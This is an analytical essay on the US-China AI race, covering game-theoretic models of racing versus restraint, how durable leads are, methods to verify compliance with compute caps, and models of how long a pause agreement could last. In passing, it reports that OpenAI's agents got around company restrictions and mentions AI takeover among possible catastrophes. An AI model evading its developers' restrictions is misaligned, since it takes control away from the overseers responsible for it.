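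In the last two rows, the state that is behind has much more reason to race than the leader, which fits the finding stated in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A leader that pauses alone is more likely to win if its lead is larger. Under the first row's other assumptions, its chance of winning against a racing rival is 18% with no lead, 38% with a lead of 0.1 and 82% with a lead of 0.3.

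A "pause" in this model, however, means development with maximum safety, and one of the two states always wins in the end, so the results are better evidence about slow, careful development than about a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the states choose only once, and they leave out domestic politics, such as elections that reward short-term success. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

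RAND, an American research organisation, has published similar work. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) accounts for what states gain from AI before anyone reaches AGI and what they believe about AGI's costs and timing. According to Roussel and colleagues, this model combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when a model includes cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control.

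### When rivals can respond to each other

Real developers can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can each change how fast they develop capability at any time, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face an ongoing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Advancing at full speed raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

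The outcome depends on whether the risk is below, between or above two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Suppose that α is 20% a year, β is 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk is the same however far the firms get ahead of safety. The cutoffs for the annual risk of disaster are then 5% and 10%. Below 5%, firms that start level with safety cannot sustain restraint. Between 5% and 10%, they may settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10%, restraint is still stable but permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival raced. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier.

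In this model, restraint requires the leader to give up its lead by waiting for the follower to catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety does. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. In practice, an American government would find it hard to defend a policy of waiting for China to catch up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rivals see its new model and respond. In the example, with a 6% annual risk and firms that discount future profits by 15% a year, restraint holds only if rivals see a new model within about two years of its development. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but their teams cannot respond to what they learn, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival for speeding up. Openness should therefore help most when it comes with an agreed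 response to cheating.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But nobody in their model wins outright, so the model leaves out the lasting advantage that supporters of racing care about most. They also assume that safety knowledge keeps advancing during a pause and that both firms can see its progress.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

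Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence. They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and China's public words and actions do not suggest to them that it is trying to beat the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the race narrative and considers it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from looser rules. Rendall and colleagues add that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

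Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited the roadmap when arguing that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". But a company's roadmap does not establish that the Chinese government has the same goal. A secret state programme might leave few public traces, so the lack of evidence for one is only moderately reassuring.

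The argument for racing depends only on China continuing to develop AI if the United States stops, not on China racing. China probably would continue, because its developers have commercial reasons to train better models and its government has not offered to cap training. But a rival developing at a normal pace takes longer to catch up than one making an all-out effort, so if the leader pauses for a given length of time, the pause shrinks its lead less.

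Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the claim that China would race whatever the United States did. They argue that an American race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by convincing China that it has to race as well. Some of their evidence from 2025 is now dated. They cited the movement of talent between countries and the many openly published models as signs that no race was under way, but the United States has since tightened its limits on rented chips and briefly stopped foreigners from using two American models. These measures look more like a race, and Chinese officials are likely to see them that way.

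Where the rival is another American company, the claim that it will carry on is weaker still, because Congress could bind both by law.

### How long a lead lasts

Past leads in AI have been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. In about a year, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had far more computing power and attracted $109 billion of private investment in AI in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

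Abiri attributes this partly to falling costs. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Ideas also spread through published models, leaks and researchers who change jobs.

The test scores probably overstate how far China caught up. When the best models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if one model is much better at harder work. The figures also end in February 2025, and later American measures may have lengthened the lead, as the reported delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 suggests. Still, little of this evidence suggests that an ordinary lead lasts for many years.

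Aschenbrenner's case depends on an intelligence explosion he expects, in which AI systems would improve AI research, the improved systems would speed it up further, and a lead of a few months would become enormous. The record of 2024 cannot rule that out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and that followers can copy more easily than leaders can invent. They also doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive, since a country might dominate rivals whose AI was fifteen steps behind but not rivals one step behind.

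Even a large lead in software would take time to become military power. Armies need drones, missiles and factories, and the supply of machines and materials limits how much better AI can speed up production. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. Nobody has evidence from a comparable case, so confidence on either side seems premature.

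### Whether the winner would be secure

A developer that wins the race also has to keep its model from being stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a widely used scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level two or three. A company that skips security work to go faster could therefore lose its model to a rival. A state that expected to lose the race might also sabotage the leader's data centres or even start a war.

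Keeping control of the system is a separate problem. OpenAI's agents, which were far from superintelligent, got around the company's restrictions twice in the summer of 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, of which better technical control over AI would directly prevent only one, a takeover by systems with harmful goals. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that follow instructions.

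Abiri examines a related claim, that a country becomes safer by dropping regulation to stay ahead. He argues that this is true only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow development significantly, and the benefits of being first outweigh the dangers of weak oversight, and he rejects all three conditions. As evidence that rules don't slow development significantly, he reports that companies find clear rules helpful, and he cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. On the dangers of weak oversight, he argues that lightly regulated models would make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier for everyone, including America's enemies.

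This is a good argument for audits, incident reports and tests before release, which cost little compared with a training run. It is a much weaker argument for a cap on training compute, because the purpose of a cap is to slow development. A company that welcomed clear rules on testing would still lose a great deal if it could not train above 10^24 FLOP. The comparison with environmental rules is also weaker when the rule limits the product itself.

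### Comparing defeat with disaster

Whether losing is worse than the dangers of racing depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad defeat would be. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk of disaster on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. That survey asked about advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from a race, which is the relevant risk here. Two governments that agree on the risk could still disagree about whether to race if they differ on how bad a disaster would be compared with defeat. In the two-by-two example, a 15% risk leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place if disaster scores 0 but turns it into an assurance game if disaster scores −6.

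Aschenbrenner fears that an authoritarian winner could impose totalitarian rule that lasts indefinitely, and Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable. If the United States in the example scores defeat at 0, no better than disaster, it still prefers mutual restraint to racing alone when the risk is 40%. But it now needs to be 67% confident in China's restraint, up from 50%. Fear of the rival is therefore a reason to demand stricter checks, but not to reject a limit that both sides keep.

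Governments' beliefs matter more here than researchers' findings. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing polls, open letters, and, from 2023, the first AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Public concern has grown, but the current American government has not acted as if it believed a disaster was more likely or worse than a Chinese victory.

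### The best case for keeping the lead

Aschenbrenner's most persuasive reply is that a country well ahead has "room to maneuver", because it can use part of its lead for extra safety work and then negotiate from strength. Anthropic follows similar reasoning in its current policy, where it promises to delay a dangerous model only while the company has a significant lead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also supports the idea, since the leader's safety rises in proportion to its lead.

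In that model, though, safety depends on the size of the lead, and racing widens a lead only if the rival doesn't speed up in response. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner also assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then persuade or force China to accept its terms. They doubt that the American government would use its lead for safety, given how little interest the Trump administration has shown in the problem. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. These objections count against relying on a lead, but they do not show that the United States would be safer without one.

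Another reply is that safety research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers learn most from the strongest models and can use them as assistants, so a pause could hold back the work that would make it safe to continue. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this but point out that speed also cuts the time available at each stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Their argument favours steady, slower progress over either a race or a complete halt. The appeal to safety research also does not address the time that laws, treaties and institutions need, however good the models are.

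*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, another supporter of racing, who thinks compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce". If he is right, the difference between the two games matters little in practice. Two governments that both preferred mutual restraint would still race, because neither could trust the other. But even imperfect inspections could prevent this. In the example with a 40% risk of disaster, each government would need to be only a little over 50% confident that the other was complying, or 67% if it considered defeat as bad as disaster.

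## How compliance could be checked

Even if two governments would both rather hold back, each still needs evidence that the other is doing so. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, argued on Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could check Soviet promises about nuclear weapons, but that with China and AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He may be right about small clusters of chips that a government hides, but he is almost certainly wrong about large data centres that it has declared.

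In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide the enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: keeping new chips from reaching uncontrolled sites, finding undeclared existing chips, and holding declared chips to permitted work. For each measure, they ask how small a site can get before the measure stops working. They call this size the enforcement breaking point and express it in training compute or an equivalent number of chips. The breaking point matters because a measure that works now can fail as training becomes more efficient.

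| Measure | Breaking point if nobody hides anything |
|---|---|
| Tracking new chips and their transfer | None in principle |
| Control of chip factories | Holds today, weakens once simpler chips are enough |
| Satellite images | About 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aircraft and drones | Similar |
| Electricity records | About 10,000, and only alongside other evidence |
| Documents and informants | Gradual, no figure |
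| Monitoring of declared chips | None in principle, but costs rise |

### Tracking new chips

A chip register would record each AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and sale to the data centre that installs it. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips leaving the factories with the number at declared sites, and a gap would mean some were missing. The supply chain suits this method because production is concentrated. TSMC dominates both fabrication and advanced packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten count only three makers of the fast memory these chips need (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), so memory sales could serve as a second count.

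No international register of AI chips exists, but sellers already keep most of the necessary records for their own accounts. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the leading chip producers to hand over their production and sales figures. American companies already publish much of this information. China would reveal more new information, because foreign inspectors at SMIC, its leading chipmaker, would learn how many working chips the company gets from each wafer, which outsiders can now only estimate. A register would show how much computing power each country has and roughly where it is, but not what the chips compute.

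Inspectors follow chips one by one, so the method doesn't stop working at any particular cap, although a low cap makes diversion easier because a violator needs fewer chips. Control of chip factories is more vulnerable in the long run. Nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, but a secret factory for weaker chips could become a threat if those chips became good enough for a dangerous model. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, because a chip factory is larger and easier to find than the data centre it would supply.

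### Finding chips that nobody declared

Millions of chips would already be installed around the world when an agreement took effect. Owners would declare most of them for the register, and inspectors would have to look for the rest.

Sales records narrow the search for hidden clusters. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving on the order of a million chips untraced, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers sites holding only 15% of the chips.

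Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure depends on this single analysis, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

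| Site (H100-equivalents) | Typical cooling | Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | Training compute in a year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Large plant | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning (fits in a 12-metre container) | 290 days | 1.3 × 10^24 |

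The times assume the same 40% of peak speed as the earlier examples.

Satellites could help enforce a cap of around 10^26 FLOP, because a site too small for them to recognise would need most of a year to exceed it. But a single container of chips could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 within ten months, so a government that wanted a cap that low would have to rely on the register and informants instead of satellites.

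These results get worse if a state tries to hide its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect a site at the upper end to be hard to hide. A site with 100,000 could repeat Grok 4's estimated training run in about five months.

Electricity records offer a separate clue, since a data centre draws a high and nearly constant load day and night. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw such loads, and the US government has identified 137 of these mines. A utility can see a load of 10 megawatts, but the load doesn't prove that AI chips are using the power. The inspected state also has to open its utilities' records, which reveal industrial activity unrelated to AI. A site may avoid the utility altogether by generating its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements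 About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) compares the 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s draw with the output of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Inspectors can settle doubts by visiting a suspect building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes guiding them with satellite images, news reports, social media posts and documents from suppliers, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. It also proposes checking declared data centres for hidden rooms. The paper concedes that a site that is underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with these methods. The legal right to make surprise visits may also go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member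 state, but none has ever done so.

People may be the best source of information about small sites. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and official interviews as feasible within a year, and a treaty could add rewards for informants. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But fewer people know about smaller sites, and detection can also depend on luck. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

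### Checking what declared chips do

As a reliable last resort, inspectors can cut the power at a declared site, so Koopmanschap and Barten think a cap of any size could be enforced there. The remaining difficulty is stopping forbidden training without blocking customers' use of permitted models or learning the operator's secrets.

One approach is to repeat part of the work. During training, the operator regularly saves the model's weights and a list of the data it used. Inspectors choose some segments at random, run them again and compare the results. If they repeat a fraction f of the segments, and m segments are false, then:

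chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^m

Repeating 1% of the segments gives a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 300 of them, but only a 39% chance if it falsified 50. The method tests whether the declared work took place but does not show what else the chips did.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses that gap by proposing that inspectors record the hash and time of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file changes but does not reveal its contents. If inspectors later asked about a particular week, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. These records would provide raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, but inspectors would need further checks to establish that the work was permitted.

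Other methods measure the chips directly. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is part of a new line of research on whether the electric current a chip draws reveals what it is computing. It cites a set of test recordings from Nvidia H200s that includes training hidden inside work declared as serving customers. This research is still at the laboratory stage, far from producing a tool that inspectors could take into a data centre.

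The most ambitious designs would build the checks into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "guarantee processor", a second chip that encrypts and authenticates everything the AI chip sends out and permanently wipes its own keys if someone breaks into it. It could count operations and prove that certain operations did not take place. In a related proposal, a training run could start only after every required government had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Both sides would have to trust the new hardware, and the millions of chips already in use don't have it.

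### Inspectors inside companies

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja think governments need not wait for any of this. In AI Frontiers in August 2026, they proposed "whole-lab inspection", under which the United States and China would station inspectors at each other's AI companies to question staff and look at the hardware. The inspectors would also have read-only access to code, messages, experiment records and data on computing use, so they could see about as much as a company's head of security but change nothing. According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already log this information, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could use AI systems to search the logs and flag possible violations.

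Such inspectors could enforce rules that cannot be enforced by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work on research without supervision, or a list of subjects in which companies may train models further. The method needs no new inventions, but it depends on the company's own monitoring, which can have gaps like the one METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI.

Choussat and Khoja answer the worry about trade secrets by pointing out that companies already protect them badly. Staff change employers, and foreign states can bribe insiders or hack the networks. The point is fair, but a rival learns less by stealing some secrets than by having access to all of them. The arms control precedent is also weaker than they suggest. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket plant in Utah for years.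 They checked what left the plant but did not read the engineers' files.

Neither government yet has this kind of access to its own companies. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and the main US agency for testing models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Chinese regulators have wider powers but less expertise, and the specialists at private institutes cannot demand access. Chinese officials may examine the training data and algorithms of public services, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory, the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have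 promised to admit would be a first test of such access, within one country.

### Limits on research

The MIRI draft includes a ban on research to keep its training cap from eroding, but the ban would be much harder to check than the cap. Scher, who also worked on the draft, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Satellites can detect sites more than a thousand times that size, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight chips.

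Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group doing secret research would eventually want a large cluster, and large clusters would be monitored. If inspectors reviewed the code of every large run, they could ask where an unfamiliar method came from. The small number of researchers, probably tens of thousands worldwide, would also help inspectors. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its present level, because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

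His paper lists 28 measures. Whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees could begin soon. A company could also host permanent auditors, as American nuclear power plants have since 1978. Automated review of research code would reveal less than a human reader would, since the program could be set to report only violations, but inspectors would need proof that it had checked all the code and that nobody had disguised violations to get past it. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained gains in ability. Such a gain would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because nobody can predict precisely how capable a permitted model should be.

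AI systems that do research themselves would undermine many of these checks. Monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people, but a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model, with no staff to interview or to blow the whistle. Governments could also use some of the 28 measures, such as monitoring researchers' devices, to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher warns of this danger and is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban.

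### Why proof of compliance can endanger a state

Inspections could in principle detect almost any violation if governments allowed enough of them. In Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the reason governments usually refuse is that the same openness helps an enemy. Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. The first state will comply if what it risks losing outweighs what it might gain. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the condition is:

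[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from success compared with punishment, and k is the cost of trying. With S at 10, G at 30 and k at 1, a 20% chance of success requires monitoring that catches at least 37.5% of attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30%, monitoring has to catch 71%.

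Monitoring needs to be closer when cheating could be fast and decisive, as a breakout in AI might be. A higher cap would require less monitoring, because exceeding it slightly would bring less of an advantage. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a limit of a hundred needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

An agreement must also limit monitoring. If inspectors learn too much, their government may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if proving compliance requires revealing that much.

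Iraq, the clearest example, had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it. Limits on battleships between the world wars succeeded because spies could count large ships without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman also find that the trade-off can change. American and Soviet negotiators accepted inspections for the INF Treaty after they came to see the risk as mild rather than severe. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises Vaynman's later book, which argues that uncertainty from political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

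The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is worst for things that are small, resemble civilian goods and share a site with other secrets. AI chips are small and mostly do civilian work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to curb a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. Some chips are run by companies that also serve the military, perhaps in the same buildings. In December 2022, the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Chinese inspectors at an American data centre with military customers might learn how much capacity the armed forces use and where the site is vulnerable. American inspectors could learn the same in China.

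The parties could exempt military sites, but each party would then have clusters that nobody checks. They might instead agree on a fixed number of exempt chips and count them at the gate. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, an allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be fairly safe, since those chips would take almost eight years to reach the cap. Under the MIRI cap, the same allowance would be enough for a forbidden training run every month.

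Privacy-preserving methods are the main reply to Coe and Vaynman. If an inspector sees only hashes, or a guarantee processor's confirmation that a run stayed under the limit, monitoring can be strict while revealing little. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up such technology for "mutually distrustful parties", although they are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks. These methods work for declared data centres but help much less with finding hidden ones, because an inspector has to enter a building that the state may have good military reasons to keep closed. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first.

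### A register that a rival runs

The United States already has part of a chip register in the records that its export controls require sellers to keep and the monthly reports that some sellers file. A treaty body could start from these.

The export records leave out most of what China would want to know, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. They also miss smuggled chips and chips made in China. Even an honest American list of exported chips would not assure Beijing that American companies were keeping to a cap.

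China also has reason to distrust the method. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A government could use the same tracking system to enforce a treaty or a blockade, and it could use a list of Chinese data centres to choose targets.

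*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper published on 24 November by Chinese, American and European researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), emphasises "mutually trusted R&D" on verification. For a chip register, that could mean sending factory records to both governments at once and letting each pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. American companies would have to show Chinese inspectors chips in Virginia and Texas, and China would have to open its own factories and data centres on the same terms.

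## How long an agreement could hold while computing power grows

Catching a violation helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, a November 2026 working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time there would be and how it changes during a pause. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and took the main features of the scenario from estimates by the AI Futures Project, which are also judgments. The paper is therefore not a forecast, and its exact dates matter less than the factors that change them.

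The scenario has a leader and a follower, which readers may think of as the United States and China. It starts when the leader's AI can do all the work of its machine-learning engineers. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

### When only the leader stops

If the leader is six months ahead and halts while the follower carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes and must rely increasingly on its own slower research. Initially, it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, for example by distilling the leader's models and using its methods. Gan calls this diffusion.

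If research speeds stay constant, the catch-up time is:

T* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × G₀ ÷ a

T* is the number of months the follower needs to catch up after the leader halts, and G₀ is the gap in capability at the halt. Each month, the follower closes a fixed amount of the gap, a, through its own research and a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ, through copying. u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from research at the moment of the halt. If u is 3.9 and δ is 13.2%, the follower needs ln(4.9) ÷ 0.132, or about 12 months.

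The 12 months are an assumption in the model. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards to the amount of copying that would make both estimates true, but nobody has measured the real amount. With the same catch-up time, the simple formula gives a share of 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

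In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months and keeps doing safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27%, but a joint pause can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers it to 7%. These results assume that the danger ends once either country reaches the top level, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. If both countries' programmes run to completion, a joint 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race.

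Slowing down at the wrong time can also backfire. In the simulation, a domestic ceiling on monthly risk, similar to the rule the AI Futures Project considers ideal, lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%. But it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when systems are very capable and a less careful follower can catch up.

### What deterring a breakout costs

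Now suppose both governments agree to stop improving their models. Gan gives each of them the same payoffs:

| Outcome for a government | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2, so a joint pause gives each government 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The order of the payoffs makes this a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both governments race.

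Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The chance that a breakout escapes notice throughout the window is e^(−mw). If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, since a race is worth more to it than waiting (1.0 against 0.6). The cheater then also gets only 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

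2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)), so m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Gan sets its cost at 27 × m for each country. A government gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 − 1.0), and it will not spend more than that on monitoring:

27 × m ≤ 1.5, so m ≤ 0.0556

An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either side gains from it. With these numbers, the window must be at least 6.9 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556).

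### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, the models stay the same, but countries keep adding new chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A government that starts cheating after two years would have 16 times as much compute as it had at the start and could do research four times as fast, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

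| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of the necessary monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but neither government would pay for it. Plan A includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as this agreement would stay worthwhile.

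A fixed deadline for detecting violations would also become too long. If the follower breaks out at month 12 and inspectors take ten months to notice, they meet a one-year standard, but the follower will have overtaken the leader more than a month before they notice. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier scheduled restart. Finke (2026) surveys existing treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and considers it still unclear which conditions should determine when governments relax the limits.

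Other assumptions give quite different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| A response takes one month to organise | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement at all |

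At half the cost, the agreement lasts about as long as needed. Gan's pause is scheduled to end after 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before it ends.

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so both governments value the pause more and have less reason to cheat, but it does not change how fast the follower can catch up. In the simulation, the research cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10% in the payoffs, as an illustration rather than an estimate. A promise to do this research would also be awkward to check, since regulators, according to the AI Futures Project, would find it very difficult to tell safety research from work on capabilities. The project would rather make companies publish the code and results.

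### Closer rivals and the effect of denial

A follower that has as much compute as the leader and does not depend on copying catches up in 4.4 months, even if it starts six months behind. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Gan finds that these rivals could not begin an agreement at the assumed cost, because catching up would have to take at least 6.9 months. At half the cost they could, because 3.45 months would be enough.

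If the rivals are equal in capability as well, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. An agreement then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement can last until month 12.4, but if six months are enough, there is no agreement.

China may be closer to these cases than the main example implies. The follower in that example does only as much of its own research as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, which makes it 13% as fast as the leader. China has roughly a seventh as much compute as the United States, which would make its research about 37% as fast under Gan's assumption about compute and research speed. Gan's agreement lasts until month 8.0 if the follower is 27% as fast as the leader, and only until month 2.5 if it is 42% as fast. The comparison is crude because neither country puts all its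 chips into one project, but it suggests that the main example's 18.9 months is somewhat optimistic.

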